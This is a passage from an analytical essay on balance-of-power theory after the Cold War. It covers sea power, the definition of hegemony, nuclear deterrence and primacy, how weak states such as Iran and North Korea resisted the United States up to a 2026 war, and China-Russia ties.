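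Levy and Thompson's finding is about relations among great powers, and leading sea powers conquered many weaker peoples overseas. They quote the British writer Norman Angell, who claimed in 1915 that "'marinism' does not encroach on social and political freedom and militarism does". Indians under British rule could have disputed this, as could the Chinese, whom Britain had forced to open their ports in the war of 1839–42. *By Land or by Sea* (2025), an essay by a historian formerly at the US Naval War College, draws a sharper contrast between continental states, which fight over territory, and maritime states, which seek wealth through commerce, although Britain did both.

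Coalitions also formed against sea powers. In 1672 England joined France in attacking the Dutch Republic, which then had the leading commercial fleet. This fits Levy and Thompson's expectation that sea powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers. The American War of Independence fits less well. France entered the war in 1778 and Spain in 1779. By the end of 1780 Britain was also fighting the Dutch, and it had no great-power ally. The coalition helped the thirteen colonies win independence but did not end British superiority at sea.

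The statistics rest on few separate cases, because only a handful of states led at sea in those five hundred years. Britain alone accounts for about two centuries. Its long lead after 1815 coincided with war-weariness among the great powers, and the American lead after 1945 coincided with fear of the Soviet army. Either condition could have kept coalitions against the leader rare even if naval power had no effect.

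### Blagden's objection

The British scholar David Blagden argued that the behaviour of leading sea powers, and other states' reactions to them, owe as much to their being islands as to their focus on navies, according to Oxford DPIR's *David Blagden publishes debate on alliance theory and sea power*. Britain is an island, and the United States is in effect one too. An island state needs a fleet but not a large army, so insularity could explain both its navy and other states' lack of fear of it.

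The two explanations are hard to separate because they mostly apply to the same countries. The Dutch Republic is a useful test because it led at sea but had land borders. It found allies against Louis XIV, but the large army it had to maintain against him helped wear out its economy. Japan in the 1930s was an island state with a strong navy, but it met a coalition after its army invaded China. This suggests, much as Levy and Thompson argue, that an island position reassures other states only as long as the army stays at home.

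Part of their answer was already in the 2010 article. They put more weight on whether a state seeks to dominate territory or markets than on its navy, since leading sea powers have also become air and space powers. This broadens the theory enough to cover the United States but makes it harder to test, because a state's aims are much harder to measure than its warships.

Blagden also objected that a study of alliances leaves out internal balancing and asymmetric balancing, in which a weaker state looks for cheap ways to offset a stronger one's advantages. Germany began building a battle fleet against Britain in 1898 but did not form a coalition against it. French naval officers in the 1880s wanted torpedo boats and fast commerce raiders because France could not afford to match the Royal Navy in battleships. A count of alliances would include neither effort, though Britain noticed both.

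The standard figures on naval strength, which Thompson compiled with George Modelski, share part of this problem. *Power at Sea*, which introduces a newer dataset, notes that they cover only great powers and only one or two types of ship in any period, and that they end in 1993. They omit the small craft, mines and land-based missiles that states now rely on heavily to keep a superior fleet away from their coasts.

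So Levy and Thompson's evidence suggests only that great powers rarely form alliances against dominance at sea. They may still arm against it. Blagden himself thought a naval posture had diplomatic advantages, and in *Sea Power is Benign Power* (Blagden, 2014) he recommended that Britain return to a less aggressive strategy centred on the sea.

### How many hegemons?

Whether balancing succeeded in Europe depends partly on the definition of hegemony. *Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009) concluded that the European and international systems had almost never had a hegemon. It defined a hegemon as a state that can order the system to suit itself at the other major powers' expense and that keeps this position for an extended period. Kaufman and his co-editors require only effective control over other states' foreign policies across most of the system.

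The table applies these two definitions, and a simple test of military strength, to four cases. The judgments are rough, and historians could dispute several of them.

| | Controls most other states' foreign policy | Orders the system at the major powers' expense for a long time | Leads militarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome after 168 BCE | Yes, around the Mediterranean | Yes | On land and at sea |
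| Napoleon, 1807–1812 | Largely, on the European continent | No, too brief | On land |
| Britain, 1815–1870 | No | No | At sea |
| United States after 1991 | No, though it had great influence over its allies | Doubtful | In most respects |

A researcher who counted military leads would find many dominant states, including Napoleon's France, but one who required lasting control would exclude Napoleon and find hardly any in modern Europe. Britain was a leading power but never became a hegemon, so the absence of a coalition against it was not a failure to prevent hegemony.

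Lebow and Valentino's finding supports balance-of-power theory's prediction that hegemonies will not last, but it does not prove the theory right. Europe could have avoided a hegemon for other reasons, including Dehio's outside powers, rebellions by conquered peoples, and bad decisions by would-be conquerors, such as Napoleon's invasion of Russia.

### The American case

The United States led on land, at sea and in the air after 1991. The clearest precedent in these studies for a state that did well both on land and at sea is Rome. Rome took soldiers and land from its neighbours after each war, and the precedent would have been alarming if American power had grown the same way. But the United States annexed none of the countries it fought after 1991, and its occupation of Iraq used up American strength instead of adding to it. Nationalism has probably reduced what a conqueror can extract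 almost everywhere, although scholars still disagree about whether conquest can be profitable in modern economies.

China had more soldiers than the United States, but only the United States could send a large army across an ocean and defeat a government within weeks. Levy and Thompson's theory therefore fits the fears of Iraq and Iran, but American ground forces did not threaten the great powers in this way. At the peak in 2007, the United States had about 170,000 troops in Iraq, a country of about 28 million people, and struggled to control it. The same ratio of troops to population in China would have required about 8 million troops, nearly six times the entire American active-duty force.

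The coordination problems in the older cases resemble the situation after 1991 more closely than the conquests do. Japan worried more about China than about the United States, and Poland worried more about Russia, just as Rhodes had worried more about Philip than about Rome. The collapse of the Soviet bloc also left few states wanting to join another coalition, much as Pyrrhus's departure did in Italy. European coalitions had drawn partly on strong states from outside the system, but by 1991 the system covered the whole world, so any new balance had to come from states already in it.

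Nexon thought the main problems of balance-of-power theory lay "elsewhere in time and space", not in the years after the Cold War. The ancient cases support his view, but they do not show how the great powers would have behaved after 1991 if the United States had been able to occupy them. That was never tested, because every state that might have led a coalition either had nuclear weapons or was protected by a state that did. India was the only partial exception until it openly tested weapons in 1998.

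## Nuclear weapons as a substitute for counter-coalitions

Napoleon's neighbours needed allies because none of them could stop his army alone. A state with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, could destroy the unipole's cities even if its own army lost. It can therefore secure its survival without matching the unipole's conventional forces or relying on partners who may back out. If this is right, Russia and China had no pressing need for a coalition after 1991, whatever they thought of American intentions.

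### Waltz, Craig and Monteiro

Waltz had argued since the early 1980s that nuclear deterrence makes security cheaper. A state that defends itself with tanks and aircraft has to keep up with its rivals', but one that threatens nuclear retaliation only needs enough warheads to do terrible damage, and more add little. Yet in 2000 Waltz still expected other powers to restore a balance. If a modest nuclear force already made China safe, it is not obvious why China would spend more to balance against the United States.

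Campbell Craig's *American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution* (2009) argues that nuclear weapons would greatly strengthen Brooks and Wohlforth's case that geography and the distribution of power keep rivals from balancing. A rival with nuclear weapons has less reason to fear conquest, and it would risk a nuclear war if it seriously challenged the United States. Balancing could therefore remain too dangerous even for a country as strong as the United States, whereas Wohlforth's account implies that it should become more attractive as the power gap narrows. But in an interview with E-International Relations, Craig doubted that deterrence could last indefinitely, and treated world government as the logical answer, however utopian.

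John Glenn, in *The flawed logic of a MAD man* (2011), objected that Craig treated security as the safety of territory alone. States also have secondary disputes, in which conventional forces still matter. India and Pakistan, for example, fought a limited war over Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, a year after both had openly tested nuclear weapons. Because of such disputes, Glenn expected a balance to return once some country or coalition was strong enough.

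Nuno Monteiro makes the fullest version of this argument in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro, 2014). He defines a great power as a state that can defend itself and sustain a large military operation in another region. Major powers can only defend themselves, and minor powers can do neither. In practice, he counts any nuclear-armed state as able to defend itself. His earlier article, *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing* (Monteiro, 2012), argued that nuclear weapons removed the need for a global balance of power, because states can use them to counter threats instead of building huge conventional forces. On this view, Russia and China had done most of the balancing they needed by acquiring nuclear weapons before unipolarity began.

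Monteiro thinks nuclear weapons are not enough to make unipolarity last, because a nuclear-armed state also needs a growing economy to stay secure in the long run. He therefore expects such a state to build up its conventional forces if the unipole tries to hold back its growth, overturns the status quo in its region, or withdraws and leaves the region's states to compete. Waltz expected a new balance whatever Washington did, whereas Monteiro thinks Washington can postpone it by defending existing borders and letting other countries get rich.

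He also uses China against Wohlforth's explanation. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), a discussion of his book, he pointed out that China's economy was already larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy had ever been. Unlike the Soviet Union, China did not compete with the United States around the world. This is good evidence that economic size alone does not explain China's restraint, although Brooks and Wohlforth can reply that modern weapons are harder to build than Soviet ones were.

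### An invented example with 200 warheads

Suppose a country has 200 warheads and a stronger rival expects a surprise attack to destroy 95 per cent of them, leaving ten. If each warhead has an independent 5 per cent chance of surviving, the attacker has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of destroying all 200. To have an even chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.65 per cent chance of destroying each one.

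Ten warheads may be on the same submarine, in which case they survive or are destroyed together. Suppose the attacker is certain to destroy the other 190 and has an 80 per cent chance of sinking the submarine. It will probably escape retaliation, but it has a one in five chance of losing up to ten cities. If each warhead would kill 300,000 people, the expected toll is 600,000 deaths. Few disputes would justify that risk, and the 80 per cent is a guess, since nobody can rehearse the attack against the real submarine.

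A one in five chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack, but no government wants to depend on a force that would probably not survive one. So nuclear weapons can prevent a war and still leave the weaker side with a reason to build more of them.

### Did the United States have nuclear primacy?

In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) doubted that Russia and China could still count on being able to retaliate. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Lieber and Press argued that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy both countries' long-range nuclear forces in a first strike, because Russian forces had decayed, Chinese forces had barely improved and American weapons had become more accurate.

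Lieber and Press modelled a surprise attack on Russia, the harder of the two cases, in which American missiles and bombers struck missile silos, the garrisons of mobile missiles, bomber bases and submarine ports. They allowed for misses and assumed that about a fifth of the American weapons would fail. The attack still had a good chance of destroying Russia's whole long-range force. They reported that the result held if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, if only 70 per cent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder to destroy.

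The assumption of surprise mattered more than any of these. Lieber and Press wrote that Russia's missile submarines had made about two patrols a year since 2000, down from 60 in 1990, and its mobile missiles spent most of their time in garrison. Russia's early-warning system also had gaps, so missiles fired from the Pacific might arrive before Moscow noticed them. But Lieber and Press conceded that an attack on an alerted Russian force would probably fail. Before ordering a strike, an American president would have had to be confident that Russia had not sent even one more submarine to sea because of a leak, an exercise or a political quarrel.

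Some critics disputed the article's assumptions about Russia's forces. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a post on a blog about Russian nuclear forces, challenged the article's description of Russia's bombers. Safranchuk (2006), a Russian nuclear analyst, described a view that the claim of nuclear primacy exaggerated the decay of Russia's arsenal and early-warning system. He reported that conservatives such as the retired general Leonid Ivashov also dismissed the claim, although one might have expected them to welcome an argument for more weapons.

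Others thought primacy would make little political difference even if it existed. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), a set of replies to the article, Jeffrey Lantis observed that American nuclear superiority had not slowed China's military modernisation or won Russian and Chinese help in stopping Iran's nuclear programme. Tom Sauer argued that one accurate, invulnerable warhead is enough to deter, because no American interest was worth a major city. He predicted that neither Russia nor China would take significant countermeasures.

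The invented example supports Sauer's view of what deters an attacker, but he neglected what the defender wants. Lieber and Press expected primacy to make the world more dangerous, according to Blair and Yali's (2006) summary of their argument, and had not claimed that it would make the United States safer. A country that doubts its weapons will survive has reason to disperse them, launch them sooner in a crisis, or build more.

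### Russian and Chinese forces since 2006

Sauer estimated China's 2006 arsenal at 80 to 130 nuclear weapons, of which only about 30 could reach another continent. China has built more since then. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gave the following estimates for January 2025.

| | Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | Total military stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 |
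| Russia | 1,718 | 4,309 |
| China | 24 | 600 |

China's nuclear arsenal has grown faster than cautious forecasters expected. In 2022 the Washington think tank CNAS used two estimates of the existing stockpile, 220 and 350 warheads, to make low projections of 490 and 620 warheads by 2030. China was at or near both figures by 2025. In December 2025 the US Defense Department still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also judged that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields.

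Russia has replaced old weapons more than it has expanded its arsenal. By 2025 it had eight new Borei-class missile submarines. The New START treaty, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each under its counting rules, expired in February 2026.

American missile defence also gives both countries reason to worry. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a system to defend the American homeland against any foreign adversary, including major powers. In May he put the cost of the system, now called Golden Dome, at $175 billion. The existing defence against long-range missiles consists mainly of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack.

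But Lieber and Press had warned that even a modest defence could be useful after a first strike, when few enemy warheads remained. The United States would need 40 interceptors to fire four at each of the ten surviving warheads in the example. If each interceptor had an independent 50 per cent chance of hitting, there would still be a 48 per cent chance that at least one warhead got through. Decoys would raise that risk, and more or better interceptors would lower it.

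It is unclear from these developments whether the attack modelled in 2006 would work today. Russia and China have more ways to retaliate, but satellites and other sensors have improved, and artificial intelligence may make hidden missiles easier to find. Still, a perfect first strike against China is harder to plan than it was when the country had about 30 long-range weapons, because its forces are larger and are based in many silos, on trucks and at sea.

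### Is a larger arsenal a form of balancing?

A government may enlarge its arsenal just to keep the same ability to retaliate. If an attack would destroy 90 per cent of its warheads, a country needs 100 to expect ten to survive. It needs 200 if the attack would destroy 95 per cent, and 500 if it would destroy 98 per cent.

Building extra warheads still counts as internal balancing under Brooks and Wohlforth's test if the country would not have built them without the unipole. Much of China's nuclear expansion probably qualifies, because India's arsenal is far smaller, Russia is a partner, and only the United States combines accurate long-range weapons with a defence against retaliation. The case is clearer for some Russian weapons. When Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater nuclear drone in 2018, he described them as a response to America's withdrawal from the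 treaty limiting missile defences. Russia said it had tested both in October 2025.

China may also want more than a secure ability to retaliate. In the roundtable, Beckley argued that if nuclear deterrence is as solid as Monteiro claims, it makes conventional war safer to fight. If China were confident that Washington would not escalate, it might be more willing to attack Taiwan. Monteiro replied that even Chinese dominance of East Asia would not end unipolarity, because China still could not sustain a war in another region. This reply defends his definition of unipolarity, but Taiwan and Japan would still have to live with a dominant China.

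The conduct of the United States challenges the theory as much as China's does. Avey (2023) discusses several books published since 2020, including one by Lieber and Press, on why nuclear-armed states, the United States above all, did not behave as if nuclear weapons had made them secure. If a second-strike force were all a state needed, Washington could have stopped improving its ability to destroy other countries' missiles. Nuclear weapons seem to have done more to remove the need for a coalition than to remove the motive to compete.

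### Where the explanation fits

Russia after 1991 fits well, because it relied more on its nuclear weapons as its conventional forces declined. In 1993 it dropped the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In June 1999, just after the Kosovo war, its forces simulated nuclear strikes in the Zapad-99 exercise after conventional forces failed to stop a simulated NATO attack. Russia objected strongly to NATO's war but had little reason to fear being the next target.

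China's restraint fits this explanation only if a small, vulnerable arsenal can deter. In the 1990s many of its few long-range missiles were in fixed positions and took time to fuel, so a well-planned American strike might have destroyed them. Waltz and Sauer would say that doubt about whether such a strike would succeed was enough to deter it. If they are wrong, the absence of a Chinese-led coalition needs another explanation, because China lacked a dependable second-strike force when the United States was furthest ahead. Monteiro attributes China's restraint to both its arsenal and America's willingness to let China grow, and we cannot separate their effects using the historical record.

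Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons. Monteiro's scheme therefore classes Japan as a minor power, like Nauru, and North Korea as a major power because it built them. He accepts that this looks odd but thinks the categories suit a study of military security. A bigger problem is that, under his theory, Germany and Japan could not defend themselves against the United States, yet neither tried to change this. American protection explains why they did not need their own nuclear weapons against Russia, China or North Korea, but not why they trusted the United States, which depends on how they saw American intentions.

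### What nuclear weapons do not protect

A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an invasion, but hardly for a tariff. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its nuclear weapons helped keep NATO troops out of the war. They did not stop Western governments from arming Ukraine or freezing about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to destroy some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers.

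China's nuclear arsenal did not prevent the United States from restricting China's access to advanced computer chips in October 2022. On Monteiro's theory, such an attempt to slow China's growth should give it a stronger reason to build up its conventional forces. Nuclear weapons also do little to hold allies or a political system together. The Soviet Union broke up despite having more than 30,000 warheads.

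## How weak and hostile states resisted without matching American power

In the first two decades after the Cold War, the United States went to war with Iraq, Yugoslavia and Afghanistan. None of them had nuclear weapons, and no great power protected them. Monteiro argued in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that unipolarity makes such wars likely. He agreed with Wohlforth that it rules out war between great powers, since there is only one, but he thought it is unusually dangerous for weak states that resist the unipole.

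### Wars without a patron

During the Cold War, a government that quarrelled with Washington could ask Moscow for help, so a local dispute could become a confrontation between superpowers. That risk did not keep the United States out of Korea or Vietnam, but fear of Chinese intervention helped keep American ground troops out of North Vietnam. After 1991 no other state could offer such protection. After Iraq's defeat that year, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."

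How war comes about depends on the unipole's strategy. Under what Monteiro calls defensive dominance, the unipole tries to preserve existing borders, alignments and the distribution of power. A hostile weak state can't be sure that this restraint will last, so it builds up its defences and, if it can, seeks nuclear weapons. When the unipole tells it to stop, the state may refuse, because obeying would certainly leave it exposed while refusing brings only a risk of war. The unipole may then attack before the weapons are ready. War can also start by miscalculation, as when Saddam Hussein wrongly expected the United States to tolerate his conquest of Kuwait in 1990.

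Under offensive dominance, the unipole demands changes that a hostile government may not survive. Monteiro's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Saddam seems to have expected France or Russia to prevent it, or American casualties to end it early.

A unipole can also disengage and let other regions look after themselves. It then fights less, but states in those regions fight one another more. Monteiro thinks disengagement would keep the unipole out of war only if it were complete and worldwide, because hostile states would otherwise keep arming against it. The United States has never tried disengaging that fully, so there is no evidence either way.

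By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 per cent. His figures for earlier periods combine all the great powers, which spent 18 per cent of their years at war between 1816 and 1945 and 16 per cent between 1946 and 1989.

The contrast depends heavily on how he counts. He starts from a standard list of wars between states, but treats the war in Afghanistan as continuing from 2001 and the one in Iraq as lasting until 2010, so most of the 13 years of war were spent in occupation. American forces fought another state's government in only four years (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003), or 18 per cent of the unipolar period. The Cold War total of 14 years evidently leaves out the Soviet war in Afghanistan, because Korea and Vietnam account for 13 of those years. Including it would raise the Cold War figure from 16 to about 28 per cent. The United States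 alone was at war in about 30 per cent of the Cold War years, so the share of years it spent at war roughly doubled under unipolarity if we count occupations.

### Four nuclear programmes

A nuclear weapon is a weak government's surest protection against invasion, for the reasons given in the previous section. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all pursued one, with very different results.

| | The programme | Other obstacles to an attack | Outcome |
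|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Ended after the 1991 war | Few | The United States invaded in 2003 |
| Libya | Surrendered from December 2003, far short of a bomb | Few | NATO bombed it in 2011 and rebels overthrew the government |
| Iran | Enriched uranium but built no bomb | Missiles, allied militias, a position beside the Strait of Hormuz | The United States bombed it in 2025 and 2026 |
| North Korea | First test in 2006, about 50 warheads by 2025 | Artillery within range of Seoul, a defence treaty with China | No American attack |

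The histories of North Korea and Libya complicate the conclusion that giving up a nuclear programme invites attack, which the table seems to support and which North Korea has publicly drawn from Libya's fate. In 1994, before North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, its artillery helped to deter an American strike when Washington considered bombing its main reactor site. Libya's programme was so far from producing a weapon that keeping it would probably not have given Muammar Gaddafi a bomb by 2011.

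A nuclear bomb costs far less than an army able to fight the United States, but sanctions can make trying to build one very expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* reports that Iran's economy shrank by 20 per cent between 2011 and 2015 as sanctions took effect. In 2015 Iran agreed to give up 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and two-thirds of its operating centrifuges for a limited period in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018.

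A government might still decide to risk seeking a nuclear weapon. Suppose its leaders believe that if they disarm, there is a 40 per cent chance that the unipole will eventually overthrow them. If they seek a bomb, there is a 30 per cent chance of a preventive war that they will lose, but once they have it, the chance of being overthrown falls to 5 per cent. Their total risk is then 33.5 per cent, so seeking the bomb is safer. If the chance of preventive war is above about 37 per cent, disarming is safer. The unipole can therefore discourage them by making its threats of war more believable or by making disarmament safer. Gaddafi's overthrow, after he had given up his nuclear programme, made the second harder.

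Monteiro expected each war against a weak state to make other weak states seek nuclear weapons faster. The Iraq war seems to have frightened North Korea into arming, and two weeks after Baghdad fell in April 2003 it told American officials that it had nuclear weapons. But the same war seems to have helped persuade Libya, which also wanted to escape sanctions, to agree that year to give up its nuclear programme.

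Iran was in the worst position of the four, because its nuclear programme was advanced enough to alarm its enemies but could not deter them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) notes that American intelligence believed Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in late 2003 and, as of 2025, had not authorised a new one.

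### Keeping the US Navy at a distance

China already had nuclear weapons, but it wanted to be able to use force against Taiwan without the US Navy intervening, as the Navy had in 1996. It has since built up denial forces, which make an area dangerous for an enemy to enter even if China cannot control it. They include submarines, mines, long-range air defences and ballistic missiles designed to hit ships. One of these missiles, the DF-21D, has a range of about 1,500 kilometres. Another, the DF-26, can reach the American bases on Guam.

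Keeping American ships away is cheaper than building an equal navy. The newest American aircraft carrier cost about $13 billion. At an assumed $20 million each, China could buy 650 anti-ship missiles for the same money, though a fair comparison would also include the cost of the satellites and radars needed to find a moving ship. China has never used these missiles in a war, but American commanders have to plan as if they work. A carrier's fighters can fly roughly 1,000 kilometres to a target and return without refuelling, so a carrier close enough to use them is within range of the missiles.

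These forces restrict the United States in one region without removing its overall lead. Suppose the United States has 100 units of military strength and China has 50. The United States needs 30 elsewhere, and distance and Chinese missiles let it use only 60 per cent of the remaining 70 near Taiwan. China would then have the advantage there, by 50 units to 42, although the United States was twice as strong overall. Off California, China could use perhaps 10 units, while the United States could use nearly all of its strength. In 2003 the political scientist Barry Posen made a similar distinction between the open seas, airspace and space, which the United States commanded, and "contested zones" close to hostile shores, where weaker opponents could do it real damage.

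The United States has responded by dispersing its aircraft and buying more long-range missiles of its own. It also wants to use denial against China. The 2026 National Defense Strategy, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026), calls for "a strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

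### Insurgents, militias and terrorists

States and movements that can't keep American troops out can try to make them leave. Insurgents killed most of the nearly 4,500 American service members who died in Iraq after 2003. In Afghanistan about 2,460 died, and in August 2021 the Taliban retook Kabul as the last American forces were withdrawing. Roadside bombs were cheap, but far more Iraqis and Afghans died than Americans. The wars changed what Washington was willing to attempt, and in 2012 the Pentagon announced that it would no longer size its forces for large, prolonged occupations.

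Terrorism had almost the opposite effect. Al-Qaeda spent about half a million dollars on the attacks of 11 September 2001 and killed nearly 3,000 people. Al-Qaeda wanted American troops out of Saudi Arabia. Most left in 2003, but by then the United States had invaded Afghanistan and Iraq.

A government can also arm militias abroad, which lets it hurt a stronger enemy away from its own territory and deny responsibility. The Pentagon blamed Iranian-backed groups for at least 603 American deaths in Iraq between 2003 and 2011. Iran also supported Hezbollah in Lebanon, Hamas in Gaza and the Houthis in Yemen. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iranian-backed forces attacked American and allied troops in Iraq and Syria more than 170 times in the months after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023.

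But Iran could not control how its enemies responded. Israel badly weakened Hamas and Hezbollah, and in December 2024 rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, Iran's ally in Syria. Iran had relied on its partners partly to keep war away from its own territory, but they were much weaker by the time Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025.

### The war with Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) lists the main American military aims as destroying Iran's ballistic missiles and navy and preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon. Donald Trump also called on Iranians to take over their government.

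Iran launched hundreds of missiles and thousands of drones, mostly at Israel and at the Gulf states that hosted American forces. It also attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Traffic almost stopped, and Brent crude rose from $72 a barrel on 27 February to $118 on 31 March. Trump acknowledged that Iran could easily send a drone or drop a mine there "no matter how badly defeated they are".

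The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in April, and the United States began blockading Iranian ports. In June they signed a memorandum under which Washington lifted the blockade and waived sanctions on Iranian oil while they negotiated a final settlement. The memorandum collapsed within weeks, after Iran attacked ships using a route close to Oman and the United States resumed its strikes. Washington reimposed the blockade in July.

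The losses were very unequal. Eighteen American service members had died and 824 had been wounded by mid-September. An Iranian human rights group counted 3,636 deaths in Iran by early April, including 1,701 civilians. The United States destroyed most of Iran's conventional navy. But the Congressional Research Service cites press reports from May that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its missiles, although the White House had said in April that American forces had razed the arsenal. By September Iran had reportedly resumed missile production.

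Iran's weapons also did lasting damage to American forces. They damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at American bases and forced the Navy to move its supply route from Bahrain to Diego Garcia, more than 2,000 miles away. In the first forty days, 42 American aircraft were lost or damaged, according to Dawn's *Congressional report details losses of 42 US aircraft in Iran campaign* (2026).

Shooting down missiles was expensive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in September that the United States had probably used between half and two-thirds of its stock of certain interceptors, and that replacing some of them would take at least five years. It put the replacement cost at $13.1 billion. If American forces fired about 2,050 interceptors, as officials told reporters in August, each would cost roughly $6.4 million to replace, enough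 to buy more than a hundred of Iran's attack drones at the usual estimates of their price. This comparison overstates Iran's cost advantage, because many interceptors were aimed at ballistic missiles, which cost much more than drones.

Iran's partners each gave it limited help. Hezbollah began firing into Israel on 2 March, and Israel responded with an offensive that displaced more than a million people in Lebanon. Militias in Iraq attacked bases and diplomatic buildings, and in September Saudi Arabia blamed groups there for strikes that closed its main oil pipeline to the Red Sea. The Houthis initially left American forces alone, partly because they feared retaliation, according to testimony by the head of American military intelligence (The Washington Times, 2026). From July they attacked Saudi Arabia and closed the southern entrance to the Red Sea to Saudi ships, but they reportedly promised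 not to attack American ships.

No state fought for Iran, but Russia reportedly supplied explosives, drone parts and intelligence on targets, and Chinese companies supplied satellite images and ingredients for missile fuel. Trump said that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping had each told him they would not sell Iran weapons. Some American allies made the war harder to fight, though not to help Iran win. Dumbacher's *Fighting Without Friends* reports that Britain at first refused to let the United States use Diego Garcia for the strikes and that Spain closed its airspace to American fighters and refuelling aircraft.

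By early December neither side had prevailed. American forces were escorting tankers through the strait, and IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reported that Gulf oil exports in November were roughly 80 per cent of their pre-war level. Iranian consumer prices had risen by almost 86 per cent in a year, according to official figures in The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’*. Iran was refusing inspections of its damaged nuclear sites until the war ended.

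Iran's missiles and militias therefore failed to deter an attack, but they made the war much more costly and helped its government survive. The threat to shipping probably did more than either to win the brief concessions in June.

Monteiro wrote in 2011 that the United States was likely to oppose an Iranian bomb, by force if necessary. Iran's lack of an ally willing to fight for it also fits his theory. But unipolarity does not explain Israel's part in starting the war, and many scholars would not call the world of 2026 unipolar.

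The war also weakened the United States elsewhere. Washington moved military equipment from Korea to the Middle East, and the interceptors it fired are unavailable for a war over Taiwan. China benefited without having to join a coalition.

### Which responses were balancing?

Monteiro describes hostile weak states as balancing internally when they arm themselves. By Brooks and Wohlforth's standard, this is right only if those states armed to check American power and would have armed less without that power. The definition of balancing used here also requires that the actor be a state and that it add to its own or its allies' military strength. A state that only uses weapons it already has is fighting or bargaining.

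| Response | Would it have been smaller without the United States? | Balancing? |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's nuclear weapons | Yes, though South Korea is also a target | Yes |
| Iraq's and Libya's nuclear programmes | Probably not by much, since both had regional enemies | Hardly |
| China's anti-ship missiles | Yes, by a great deal | Yes |
| Iran's missiles, drones and mines | Partly, since Iraq and Israel were also enemies | In part |
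| Iran's arming of Iraqi militias after 2003 | Yes, because American troops were the main target | Yes, on a small scale |
| Iran's arming of Hezbollah | Somewhat, but Israel was the main target | Mostly not |
| Taliban and al-Qaeda attacks | Yes, but neither was a government when it attacked | No |
| Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz | Yes, but it used existing weapons | No |

After 1991, some states that could not hope to equal the United States still engaged in hard balancing against it, mostly by building up their own forces. North Korea made itself much harder to attack but gained little ability to influence events beyond its region. China's forces matter more, because they protect a state that could also build a navy able to operate far from home.

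## Whether China, Russia and BRICS have begun to balance

China has armed itself against the United States, but it would need a partner to form a balancing coalition. The most likely one is Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal and its own disputes with the United States. The two countries have grown closer over the past thirty years, and since 2022 China has helped Russia sustain its war in Ukraine. But they have never promised to defend each other, and their cooperation could be explained equally well by separate regional ambitions or by a common effort against American power.

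### From a border settlement to the war in Ukraine

The partnership between China and Russia began with a border problem that had little to do with the United States. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in a border river in 1969, and both countries then kept large armies along the frontier. By the 1990s Russia could not afford this, and China had better uses for the money. They settled most of the border in 1991 and declared a strategic partnership in April 1996.

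Pacific Forum (2001) called the treaty that China and Russia signed in July 2001 the "Everything-and-Nothing" treaty. Article 9 of the *Treaty of Good-Neighborliness and Friendly Cooperation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2001) obliges the two countries to consult, a much weaker duty than the immediate military help required by the Sino-Soviet alliance of 1950. The treaty's firmer promises are that neither country will use nuclear weapons first against the other, aim strategic missiles at it, or join an alliance that harms its security. These promises help both countries in disputes elsewhere, because neither has to guard against the other. After 2022, for example, Russia could send troops from its Far East to Ukraine.

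Western sanctions over Crimea in 2014 made Russia more willing to depend on China. That May it signed a thirty-year gas contract with Beijing, and it soon agreed to sell China advanced fighters and air-defence missiles that it had been reluctant to export. On 4 February 2022 the two governments announced a partnership with "no limits", and twenty days later Russia invaded Ukraine. China then bought much of the oil, gas and coal that Russia could no longer sell in Europe.

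Xi Jinping received Vladimir Putin in Beijing in May 2026, four days after a summit with Donald Trump, as the Asia Society notes. The two leaders extended the 2001 treaty and signed about 40 agreements. In a joint statement on world affairs, quoted in Sputnik's *Putin, Xi Adopt Joint Statement on Deepening Russia-China Ties* (2026), they attacked "hegemonism and bloc confrontation". In another statement, translated by the newsletter Sinocism, they described their own relations as "non-alliance, non-confrontation" and not aimed at any third country. Their prime ministers used almost the same words in a joint communiqué in October 2026. Governments have reasons to play down an alliance or exaggerate one, so what China and Russia do for each other is better evidence than what they say.

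### What each side gives the other

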